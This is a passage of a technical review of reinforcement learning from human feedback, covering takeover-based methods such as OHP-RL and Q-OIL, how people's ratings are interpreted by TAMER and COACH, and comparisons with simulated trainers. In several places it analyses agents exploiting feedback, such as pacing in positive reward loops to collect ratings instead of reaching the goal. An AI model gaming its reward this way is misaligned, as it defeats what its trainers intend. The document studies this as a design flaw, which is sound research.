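If the action is a single number, such as a steering angle, this push ends at the person's action. Suppose the agent steered 5 degrees right and the person steered 10 degrees left. The term favours angles further left until the policy reaches 10 degrees left. Beyond that point, the distances to both actions grow equally, so their difference stays the same. The takeover therefore favours steering at least 10 degrees left, and the task reward can determine the exact angle.

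The gate, β(s), is a small network that sets how strongly each takeover affects the policy. Its target in a takeover state is

1 / (1 + e^−(Q(s,a_h) − Q(s,a)))

If the critic values the person's action at 0.8 and the policy's current choice at 0.3, the target is 0.62. If the policy improves and the two values swap, the target falls to 0.38. With a single reward of 1 for success, values lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73 and never removes the preference entirely. In states the robot handles by itself, training pushes the gate towards 0, so takeovers in similar states gradually lose their influence.

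Mo and colleagues trained a robot arm to press a bell from above, push a ball and move a bag of sand. The table shows how often each method succeeded without human help. SiLRI adjusts how closely it imitates the person based on how uncertain their corrections seem.

| Method | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| PVP, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
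| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |

OHP-RL clearly led only on the ball task. It tied with two other methods on the bell and nearly tied with SiLRI on the sandbag. The comparison with PVP is also indirect, because Mo and colleagues gave PVP the task reward and replaced its target of +1 with 0.1, which they applied only to the first step of each takeover.

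OHP-RL showed a clearer advantage over imitation in a different test on the sandbag. When the operator only moved the arm away from danger, without bringing it closer to the goal, SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. This fits how OHP-RL uses takeovers, because a correction can point in a useful direction even when the movement itself isn't worth copying.

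Letting the gate vary seems to matter more than the formula used to set it. On the bell task, a constant β of 0.5 reduced success to 76%. But when Mo and colleagues trained the gate towards 0.5 in takeover states and towards 0 elsewhere, success returned to 100%, although pressing the bell took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. The preference term couldn't replace the task reward, since the robot succeeded only 34% of the time without the usual reinforcement learning update to its policy.

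### Q-OIL: a bonus that stays out of the TD target

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) uses takeovers mainly to guide exploration, as Human Guided Exploration does with comparisons. In the pilot study, people's corrections were often far from the best available action, so Q-OIL is designed to have the robot try those actions without committing to them. It adds a small bonus, b, to every step in which the person is in control.

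A bonus for takeovers resembles the reward of +1 that taught driving agents to misbehave. Suppose the bonus b is 0.025 per step and γ is 0.99, the values used in most of the experiments, and a takeover lasts 20 steps. If one critic learned from both the task reward and the bonus, the bonuses would be worth about 0.46 at the start of the takeover. They would raise the value of the mistake just before it by 0.99 × 0.46, or about 0.45, which is almost half the reward for completing the task.

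Q-OIL avoids this with two critics, which have the targets

task critic: r + γQ_task(s′,a′)

optimistic critic: r + b + γQ_task(s′,a′)

where a′ is the action the policy would take next, and b is 0 whenever the robot acted by itself. The policy follows the optimistic critic, so it favours the person's actions. But both targets take the value of the next state from the task critic, which has never received a bonus. The mistake before the takeover therefore gains nothing from it.

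This is close to action biasing, one of the two techniques that worked best in Knox and Stone's experiments. In both methods, the person's signal affects which action the agent chooses, but the TD targets contain only the task's reward. Q-OIL also trains the policy to imitate takeovers, but with a low weight of 0.1.

The bonus also shrinks without a schedule. If the person has taken an action 10 times in some state and the robot has since taken it 90 times by itself, the optimistic critic learns an average bonus of a tenth of b. An action that only the person has taken keeps the full bonus, which still encourages the robot to try it.

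Four people tested Q-OIL on two simulated tasks, lifting a block and moving a can. Each person trained six methods once on each task, for 48 runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed less human help than the methods it was built to improve on. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available.

On a real robot arm, one operator trained Q-OIL and other methods to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Teegavarapu and colleagues report 10–50% higher success for Q-OIL, with almost 30% less human effort. They tested the pen task from 20 starting positions and the other two tasks in 10 trials each, so the smallest gains could reflect a difference of only one or two trials.

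Q-OIL was also used to improve a vision-language-action model, a large network trained in advance to turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The model stayed fixed while a smaller policy learned to adjust its actions. The comparison method, BC+RL, combined imitation of takeovers with reinforcement learning but gave no bonus.

| Two-armed task | Test trials | Success with Q-OIL | Success with BC+RL | Steps under human control, Q-OIL | Steps under human control, BC+RL |
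|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 30 | 50% | 0% | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 10 | 70% | 30% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The coffee result is seven successes against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The backpack result is much clearer, but it appears to come from a single training run of each method, so another run might have given a different result.

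The evidence for the second critic comes from simulation. In a grid of 400 squares, a single critic spread the bonus over every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two critics, the values rose towards the goal and the agent reached it. Teegavarapu and colleagues then varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 on three simulated robot tasks, with a program taking over instead of a person. As the bonus grew, success stayed stable with two critics but fell with one. At 0.5, a single critic would assign an endless takeover a value fifty times the reward for completing the task.

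## Do people judge an action against the agent's current behaviour, and do they count the future?

Algorithms that learn from human feedback make different assumptions about two empirical questions. The first is whether a person rates the same action differently once the agent's behaviour has changed. The second is whether a rating already accounts for the action's future consequences or the agent must work those out itself.

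The table shows whether each interpretation of a rating depends on the agent's current behaviour and whether it counts the future. TAMER treats a rating as a measure of long-run worth, which Zhang and colleagues tie to the policy the trainer has in mind. COACH treats it as a measure of the advantage.

| What a rating measures | Does it change for the same action as the agent improves? | Does it already allow for later consequences? |
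|---|---|---|
| Reward | No | No, so the agent has to add up future ratings |
| Long-run worth under the trainer's intended policy | No | Yes |
| Advantage over the agent's current policy | Yes, and its sign can change | Yes |
| Whether the action is right | No | Yes, if the trainer looked ahead when deciding what is right |

### The same step after three different histories

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether ratings depend on the agent's behaviour by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step, participants gave a rating on a slider from −50 to 50, whose labels ranged from a mild electric shock to treats, with "Do Nothing" at 0.

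Participants were told that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and they saw examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. Each dog behaved as described for two episodes. In the third episode, every dog took the alright route, so the first step was the same in all three groups.

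| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Ratings of the formerly bad dogs differed significantly from those of both the alright and the good dogs (p < 0.01), while the alright and good groups did not differ significantly from each other. Ratings in each group also differed significantly from zero, though the positive ratings of the formerly bad dogs did so at the 5% level only in a one-sided test.

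The sign of a rating can therefore depend on what the agent did before. This conflicts with every reading in the first table except the advantage, but the ratings don't match the advantage either. If a dog always takes the alright route, the first step of that route has an advantage of 0, because it is what the dog's policy already does, yet people gave it −18.3. They seem to have compared this dog with the shortest route, which they were supposed to teach, whereas people with a bad dog gave the dog credit for improving.

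COACH could still work despite some of this, as long as people took the same 18 points off every action in the state. The analysis covers only one step, so it can't show whether they do, and the experiment is therefore stronger evidence against TAMER's assumption than for COACH's. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a dog's current policy from that of its history, so people may have been reacting to a change since the last episode.

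### Fading praise and tired trainers

If ratings are advantages, praise for a correct action should fade as the action becomes a habit. Several studies found that trainers gave less feedback over time, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that fatigue could also explain this. People teaching the simulated kitchen robot, however, gave more feedback as training went on.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues measured the size of ratings instead of their number. In one experiment, 41 people trained a virtual dog to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. It improved over the first four "days" of training and then made no mistakes for the next seven.

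On a scale from −1 to 1, people's rewards for correct steps before the final one fell by about 0.05 a day. The rewards were still about 0.4 after the seven perfect days, and at that rate would have taken another nine days to reach zero. A correct step by a dog that never makes mistakes has an advantage of 0, so people kept praising correct steps for longer than the advantage predicts.

While the dog's ability was changing, participants' estimates of it had an average correlation of 0.93 with its true ability. This supports COACH's assumption that trainers can infer a policy from behaviour. Their estimates of how much the dog had improved since the day before were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.49. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid more attention to how agents learn from feedback than to how users judge whether their feedback improved a policy.

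Fatigue could still explain part of the decline. The slider started at "doing nothing" each time, so a bored participant who moved it less would have given smaller rewards. A better test would be to make the agent perform worse late in training. People who judge it against its current behaviour should then praise correct steps more again, while tired people should not. The dog did get worse on the last day of this experiment, but the main analysis of rewards excludes that day.

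In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier paper on this research, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) proposed that ratings mark actions as right or wrong. They acknowledged that this doesn't fully explain fading rewards, and suggested that teachers may also consider what the learner has done before. The two ideas together fit both dog experiments better than either does alone, because people keep praising correct behaviour after it has become a habit but also give credit for improvement.

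### What happens when agents add up the ratings

Testing whether people count the future is harder, because a single feedback score doesn't show what the person was thinking about. Knox and Stone investigated this by giving agents different discount factors, since an agent should need to look ahead only if its trainer hasn't already done so.

Knox and Stone published parts of this work in 2012 and 2013, and the full set of six experiments in 2015. In one experiment, they recruited 50 people online to train agents in the 30-square maze, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each agent had a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and training stopped when the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Knox and Stone excluded incomplete or unsuitable sessions, which left 42.

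Significantly more agents reached the goal five times with γ = 0 than with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1. All ten trainers of the γ = 0 agents gave more praise than punishment. Trainers tended to give a smaller share of praise at higher discount factors. Within each group, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than all the others.

The success at γ = 0 shows that people's ratings guided the agent towards the goal at each step. The far-sighted agents may have failed because they counted the future twice, but positive circuits could also explain their failure.

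In the version without episode endings, which had 107 usable sessions, agents with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 did about equally well. Trainers' generosity no longer varied with the discount factor, except at γ = 1.

This result counts against the most literal long-run reading, in which a trainer rates each step by its discounted value, giving 1 for reaching the goal, 0.99 for a correct step one square earlier, and so on. These ratings would average about 0.91 over the 19-step route but about 0.99 for an agent pacing back and forth next to the goal, so a far-sighted agent would keep pacing. Knox and Stone's agents learned the route instead. Labels of right and wrong wouldn't cause this problem, and neither would advantages over the best policy, because both make correct steps the most rewarding everywhere. The objection doesn't apply to TAMER, which uses only the order of the ratings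 within each state. Trainers also had only two keys, one for praise and one for punishment, so they could express finer differences only by pressing more often.

An experiment with Mountain Car suggests the same. Two of the researchers from Knox and colleagues trained agents for ten episodes while the agents also learned from the task's reward. With reward shaping, performance improved at first, collapsed within 50 episodes after the trainers stopped, and took about 100 more episodes to recover. With action biasing, there was no such collapse. Knox and colleagues attribute the collapse to TD bootstrapping on the predicted ratings. However, the ratings had a weight of up to 10 in a task where each step had a reward of −1, so they may simply have outweighed the task's reward.

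### Praise as a message

Ho and colleagues tested directly whether people design their ratings for a learner that tries to collect as much reward as possible. In their first experiment, 39 people rated each of the 24 possible single moves on a three-by-three grid. A different dog made each move, so no dog had a history of earlier moves.

Someone who expected dogs to maximise rewards would avoid creating any loop whose rewards add up to more than zero, but 36 of the 39 people left at least one of these positive reward cycles. The ratings for one six-step loop, up the path and back through the garden, added up to 1.20 on average. Generous rating overall can't explain this, because the average over all moves was −0.03. Thirty-five of the people said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, so they did expect dogs to take later rewards into account.

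Whether the feedback was physical or verbal made little difference. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, half of whom could give only physical feedback, ranging from a shock to a biscuit, and half only verbal feedback. Positive cycles appeared in the ratings of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

But the participants did not all rate the same way. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded moves onto the path even when the dog was walking away from the house. Most of them had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they hadn't misunderstood it. Ho and colleagues suggest that this group may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first. From such ratings, the agent can learn which moves are allowed but little about which of them lead to the goal. TAMER and COACH would both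 have trouble learning the whole task from them.

In three further experiments, 540 people trained agents that actually learned from the ratings. Some agents were designed to maximise the ratings, and others to treat them as evidence about what the trainer wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but had much more success teaching the whole task to the agents that treated ratings as evidence. In simulations, every type of agent was able to learn the whole task from a program that punished mistakes and gave rewards only for reaching the goal.

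People didn't reduce their rewards for correct steps along the way when an agent exploited those rewards. This held for dogs and for a virtual four-year-old child. Knox and Stone found that trainers punished far-sighted agents more, which seems to contradict this result. But their comparison covered all ratings, not just those for correct steps, and an agent that keeps going in circles makes more mistakes for its trainer to punish. People may therefore punish such an agent more without rewarding its correct steps any less.

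Research on punishment between people also supports the idea that feedback is a message. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates disapproval to work as well as a harmful one.

These results are strong evidence against treating ratings as rewards to add up, but much weaker evidence for any particular alternative, because an agent can act on each rating directly whether it treats the rating as a label, a long-run value or an advantage.

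### When people take over

A takeover is also a judgement. In the pilot study for Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues examined what prompts people to take over. Eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, which gave 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. To judge the actions, the researchers trained a separate policy and value function for each task.

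The quality of the robot's latest action was almost the same just before takeovers as at other times. People tended to take over after the robot's progress over a longer period, measured by the change in the state's value, had stalled or reversed. On held-out test data, a rule based on recent progress caught 61% of takeovers, and 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A rule based on single actions caught 45%, and 11% of its predictions were correct. Most of both rules' predictions were false alarms, but both did better than random guessing, which scored 8% on each measure.

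This doesn't mean that people ignore the quality of individual actions. Suppose the best policy needs 50 more steps to earn a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, the state is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. One wasted step produces a TD error of

0.99 × 0.605 − 0.605 ≈ −0.006

which is hard to notice. Ten wasted steps add up to −0.06. People may be reacting to the accumulated loss, much as the regret model assumes when they compare clips.

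The study's participants took over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do this, the finding partly reflects those instructions.

Their corrections were often poor. On average, they led to routes 3.16 times as long as the best available, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took control. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections, so an algorithm that always marks it as better would often be wrong. These figures may make the corrections look worse than they were, because the reference policy could undervalue a different solution that also works, such as grasping an object from the other side.

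The pilot results suggest that a takeover is a judgement on a stretch of behaviour, made with the goal in mind. RLIF's penalty on the last action before a takeover fits this only if TD learning carries the penalty back to the steps that caused the delay. The study doesn't show whether people judge the robot against its own current behaviour, because the progress rule uses the same threshold throughout training.

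### An experiment that would separate the readings

A decisive experiment would use a task with known values and vary the agent's behaviour independently of the action being rated. Using the earlier state with three actions worth 2, 6 and 10, participants would watch one agent that usually takes the worst action and another that usually takes the best, then rate all three actions for each agent.

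If ratings measure long-run worth, the middle action should get the same positive rating for both agents. If they mark actions as right or wrong, it should get the same negative rating for both, because a better action exists. If they measure the advantage, people watching the poor agent should praise the action and people watching the good one should criticise it. Having people rate all three actions would also show whether the ratings differ in the way COACH needs.

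A test of whether people count the future should include some actions that look good immediately but lead to a visibly worse outcome, and others that look bad immediately but lead to a better one. If people rate only immediate reward, they would favour the first kind. Participants would need to know the task well enough to foresee the outcomes, since otherwise a short-sighted rating might only mean that they didn't know what would follow.

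The agents' histories should vary too. Two agents could end up behaving identically after one has improved and the other has got worse. Each action would then have the same advantage for both agents, so any difference in ratings would show that people are responding to the change. Some agents should also get worse near the end of a session, to help tell whether praise falls because participants are tired. Using recorded behaviour would keep participants from adapting to how an agent responds, and a second round with learning agents could then measure how much participants adapt.

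## How the learning rules are compared, and what the comparisons assume

Testing a learning rule with people alone is hard because nobody knows exactly what each person means by a rating. Researchers therefore also use simulated trainers, which give ratings according to a chosen interpretation. The results depend on that interpretation and on details such as how each agent explores and when an episode ends.

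### Nine combinations in a grid world

MacGlashan and colleagues ran such a test on a grid 8 squares wide and 5 high. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the other corner on the same long edge. It lost a point for entering any of the six squares between them, so the best route went around those squares and took 9 steps.

Q-learning, TAMER and COACH each learned from three kinds of feedback:

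- Task feedback was the task's own reward: 5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a penalised square and 0 for everything else.
- Action feedback added a rating of 1 for each action that matched an optimal policy.
- Improvement feedback was the exact advantage of each action under the agent's current policy.

MacGlashan and colleagues ran each combination 99 times, cut episodes off at 1,000 steps, and compared the median number of steps to the goal.

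| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Best | Could fail to learn | Poor without an eligibility trace; reasonable with one, but slower than Q-learning |
| Action | Failed | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| Improvement | Poor for most of the training; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first, with a median near COACH's after about 10 episodes; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

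Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. Under task feedback, TAMER and the version of COACH without eligibility traces applied the 5 points for the goal only to the last step, so the earlier steps got no credit. Under action feedback, Q-learning ran into positive circuits, which are loops that earn net positive reward. With its discount factor of 0.99, stepping forward and back forever was worth about 50 points, while the best route was worth about 12.

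The improvement results are harder to interpret because the algorithms also explored differently. Q-learning always took the action with the highest value and broke ties at random. TAMER took a random action 20% of the time. COACH chose actions with softmax probabilities and used a small step size of 0.05.

Suppose all four moves in a square start out equal and the trainer rates one of them 0.5. TAMER then ranks that move highest and chooses it 85% of the time. COACH raises the move's probability from 25% to only about 25.5%, so it still tries the others almost as often as before.

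The two update rules were also closer than their names suggest. The formula that MacGlashan and colleagues give for TAMER in this test is

score ← score + 0.2 × rating

TAMER normally subtracts a predicted rating, but this formula doesn't. It is the simple actor-critic's update with a rating in place of the TD error, which is how COACH treats feedback. If the program followed this formula, TAMER and COACH differed mainly in how they turned scores into actions and how fast they learned.

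This may explain why some TAMER runs never improved. An agent that moves at random often enters penalised squares, so staying away from them is an improvement and earns praise. TAMER could quickly learn to stay at the far side of the grid, where it would rarely find the goal. If its policy needs about 1,000 steps to reach the goal and γ is 0.99, the goal's 5 points are worth only 5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0002. The advantage of a step towards the goal is then too small to change this behaviour. COACH changes its behaviour more slowly, so it is more likely to find the goal before it learns to stay at the far side.

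Q-learning had a different problem. If an agent always takes the same action in a state, that action's advantage is exactly 0, however bad the action is. An agent going back and forth between two squares therefore gets no negative feedback. Its values for those moves still shrink, but only by about 0.2% per update at the settings used, which fits the long periods of poor performance.

### A second grid world with different results

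Shah and colleagues compared Q-learning, TAMER and episodic COACH on a 10-by-10 grid. They ran each agent ten times for 150 episodes of up to 1,000 steps and plotted the average reward. Episodic COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with the task's reward and had difficulty with advantages. Shah and colleagues didn't test the original COACH, so their results can't show whether the discount weight they restored improves learning.

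Two of these results appear to contradict the 2017 test. Q-learning succeeded with policy feedback, which is 1 for an action that matches the trainer's policy and 0 for any other. In 2017 it had failed with action feedback, which is similar. TAMER struggled with advantage feedback, although its median in 2017 had come close to COACH's.

The difference in feedback can't explain Q-learning's success. Policy feedback has no bonus for reaching the goal, so it gives an agent even less reason to finish than action feedback does. More random exploration might take the agent to the goal by chance, but it wouldn't make finishing worth more than pacing. A discount factor below about 0.62 would make finishing worth more, but Shah and colleagues don't report the one they used.

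The end of the episode is a more likely explanation. Shah and colleagues' argument for Q-learning adds up an endless series of ratings of 1, so the agent must keep earning them after it reaches the goal. They used the simple_rl software library, whose documentation (Abel, *simple_rl package*) lists an option to send the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal. The option is off by default, and they don't say whether they turned it on.

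A different measure could also have hidden a failure. The *simple rl* library records and plots the rewards each agent receives (Abel, 2019). If the ratings served as those rewards, an agent that paced for 1,000 steps would collect 500 points, while one that walked 18 steps from one corner to the opposite one and stopped would collect 18. The pacing agent would look far more successful on this plot, but it would get the worst possible score on the 2017 measure, steps to the goal.

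The library also saves every setting in a file so that others can repeat an experiment. That file would probably settle the question.

The results for TAMER may not conflict. Shah and colleagues cite the 2017 test as evidence that TAMER does well with advantages, but this is true only of the median, which stays the same however badly the worst 29% of runs do. An average includes those runs, and if 29% of runs fail, ten runs have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.71¹⁰) of including at least one failure. Q-learning's better result with advantages could be luck, because at a failure rate of 14%, ten runs have a 22% chance of including no failures.

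The two studies also used different versions of TAMER. Shah and colleagues describe the original version, which ignores ratings of 0 and never acts at random. Once the agent settles on an action, that action's advantage is exactly 0, so the agent skips the update and keeps choosing the same action.

The random actions in the 2017 version avoid this. Suppose the favourite action is worth 2 and three others are worth 6. If the agent takes the favourite 85% of the time, the state value is 2.6, so the favourite gets −0.6 and each alternative gets 3.4, and the agent learns that the alternatives are better. Shah and colleagues write that TAMER needs "sufficient exploration", but they don't say whether their test added any.

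### What the simulated trainers assume

Most of the conditions in these tests favour one algorithm over another.

| Assumption | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| The trainer knows the exact advantage | Favours COACH, because its convergence argument asks for such ratings |
| The trainer rates every step | Favours COACH over TAMER, because TAMER can reuse its predictions when the trainer is silent |
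| The trainer responds without delay | Makes every algorithm look better than it would with people, and removes the need for TAMER's credit window and COACH's fixed delay |
| Each algorithm has its own exploration rule | Hurts Q-learning under improvement feedback, and adds random steps to TAMER's count |
| The researchers choose the parameters | Tends to favour the algorithm they know best |
| Each state has its own entry in a table | Hides TAMER's ability to generalise, but also its tendency to forget when similar situations share parameters |
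| Human time costs nothing | Favours algorithms that learn slowly but reliably |

COACH's win depends most on the first assumption, that the trainer's feedback equals the advantage. People's ratings of virtual dogs didn't equal the advantage, so the test shows only what COACH can do with ideal feedback. The ranking might be different with a trainer who keeps praising a good habit.

The effect of parameter choice is less clear. MacGlashan and colleagues report trying several settings for Q-learning and keeping the best, but they don't describe a similar search for TAMER or COACH. They also ran COACH without a trace in the main comparison, which put their own algorithm at a disadvantage under task feedback.

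Counting human time would change the comparison considerably. A run that reaches the 1,000-step limit in all 100 episodes uses 100,000 ratings, which would take a person almost 28 hours at one rating per second. Even an agent that took the best route from the start would receive 900 ratings in 100 episodes. Deep COACH's trainers, by contrast, gave fewer than 100 ratings for each Minecraft task.

### Do simulated takeovers give the right ranking?

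A simulated trainer can be useful without copying people exactly. It may be enough for algorithms to rank in the same order with the simulated trainer as with people. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this for takeovers. They ranked six methods by final success rate, first with four people and then with three simulated trainers.

One simulated trainer took over at random, as often as people did. Another reacted to poor individual actions, as in RLIF's simulations. The third, which Teegavarapu and colleagues proposed, was more likely to take over when the robot had made little recent progress, meaning that the value of its state had changed by less than a set threshold over the last few steps.

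Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted the threshold and the number of steps to data from their pilot study. The fitted rule responds when the value falls by more than 0.158 within nine steps. For a robot 50 steps from success, with γ = 0.99, a fall of that size corresponds to moving about 30 steps further away. The fitted model therefore reacts more to clear setbacks, such as a dropped object, than to a robot standing still.

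The six methods ranked in the same order under the progress model as they did with people, a rank correlation of 1. The rankings under the other two models matched less closely. HIL-SERL did better when takeovers were random and worse when they depended on single actions, which favoured HG-DAgger. A researcher who used only one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which method to use with people.

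But a perfect correlation between two lists of six is limited evidence. The ranking with people came from 48 runs on two simulated tasks, or eight runs per method. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn in the time available, so their order at the bottom may be due to chance. If those two had changed places, the correlation would have been

1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.94

The six methods were also closely related. Two were versions of Q-OIL, and a third, BC+RL, is Q-OIL with a bonus of zero. The model and the ranking test used tasks from the same set, so the result doesn't show whether the model would work for driving or for a different kind of robot.

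The simulated trainer's skill also affects the ranking. Teegavarapu and colleagues generated corrections from policies with different success rates. When the policy always succeeded, most methods learned well and imitation was competitive. Q-OIL had its largest lead with the weakest policies, which succeeded 42–58% of the time. Tests therefore favour methods that copy the trainer when the simulated trainer is perfect, and methods that learn from the task's reward when it is poor.

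### Measuring results and human effort

Researchers also disagree about what counts as doing well. The number of steps to the goal measures an agent's efficiency, but it is the same for a near miss and a hopeless run if both reach the time limit. Return includes every reward and penalty but can mislead when the rewards are the trainer's own ratings. Success rate is easy to understand but doesn't measure speed. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore also report successes per 1,000 steps, which were on average 90% higher for Q-OIL than for the other methods on the real robot arm.

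Measures of human effort can also give different results. When Q-OIL learned to put a bottle in a backpack, the operator took over 17 times, compared with 36 times for BC+RL, a reduction of 53%. But the share of steps under human control fell by only 28%, from 25.2% to 18.1%. If both runs had about the same number of steps, the average takeover lasted about 50% longer with Q-OIL. Which figure matters more depends on whether starting a takeover or steering the robot is harder for the operator.

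*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 studies in which real people gave feedback to robots. The most common measure of feedback was its quantity, which eight studies reported. Only two measured whether the feedback was correct, and one measured its timing. Five measured mental workload, usually with NASA TLX, a questionnaire on how demanding a task feels. Many studies had fewer than 25 participants, and those in the larger studies weren't representative of the people who would use the robots.

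Many researchers try to reduce the number of ratings. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats feedback as limited and reports matching the performance of methods that receive full feedback while using almost half as much. This saves effort only if the remaining ratings take no longer to give and the person doesn't have to watch the robot the whole time in case it requests a rating.

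Counting ratings also doesn't measure how informative they are. Coroiu and colleagues tested this in virtual reality with 44 people who sorted crates while a robot carried them to and from a workstation. Participants gave a thumbs up or down for whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. One group could rate the robot whenever they wanted, and the other received a prompt after every third delivery.

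People who were prompted for ratings gave an average of 9.2, compared with 5.2 for people who rated voluntarily. But 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78% of the voluntary ones, and the voluntary ratings were much more closely related to how safe people said they had felt.

The prompts came just after a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. The robot always stopped before a collision, so people may have considered even an uncomfortable distance "sufficient". Coroiu and colleagues excluded four people who gave no feedback, which may hide a drawback of voluntary ratings. No robot learned from the ratings, so the experiment doesn't show which set of ratings would have produced better behaviour.

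Prompts produced 76% more ratings, and Coroiu and colleagues found no credible difference in workload or in the time spent on each rating. They conclude that prompts produced more data without extra effort. But if each rating takes equally long, the total time also rises by 76%. The range of plausible differences in workload was also wide, so one method may still be more tiring.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

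To compare interpretations of feedback, researchers would need to change only the update rule. For example, three agents could use the same softmax rule to choose actions and the same features to describe states. One would use the rating as the reward in a TD error, another would learn to predict the rating, and the third would use the rating directly to update its policy. Researchers would tune each agent separately, including how much it explores, because a setting that suits one update rule may not suit another. Each agent would get the same number of trial runs for tuning.

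The comparison should also use the same discount factor for every agent and the same rule for what happens at the goal. Running each task both with and without ending the episode at the goal would show whether an agent fails because it misinterprets the ratings or because it prolongs the episode to collect more of them. Researchers could then turn off learning, exploration and human help, and score the agents on how well they do the task.

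When people train the agents, researchers can't keep the ratings the same for every agent. If ratings depend on an agent's current behaviour, those recorded with one agent may be misleading for another. Researchers can instead fix the instructions, the interface and the total human time, including practice, watching and resetting the robot. Each person could train every agent in a random order without knowing which algorithm it uses. In the TurtleBot experiment, by contrast, the trainer was one of COACH's designers.

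Simulated trainers would still be useful for finding out when a method fails. They should include some that respond late, praise too much, stop giving feedback when satisfied or misunderstand the task. A model fitted to people's feedback should also be tested on tasks and participants not used to fit it, so that a correct ranking is evidence that the model generalizes.

Shared software can help with record-keeping. *Themis* (Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos, 2026) describes a platform that runs experiments with real or simulated trainers in more than 200 environments. The platform saves the settings and keeps the task's true reward for comparison, even when the agent learns from feedback. It currently uses one learning algorithm, an actor-critic, and collects preferences between pairs of clips, so researchers would have to add TAMER and COACH themselves.

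The largest obstacle is having too few runs. Researchers would need about 117 runs of each algorithm to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 29% failure rate from a 14% one at the usual 5% significance level. Simulations can easily provide that many, but GUIDE's study, one of the larger ones with people, had 50 participants. Studies with people can detect large differences in typical performance, but most are too small to show which algorithm fails less often.
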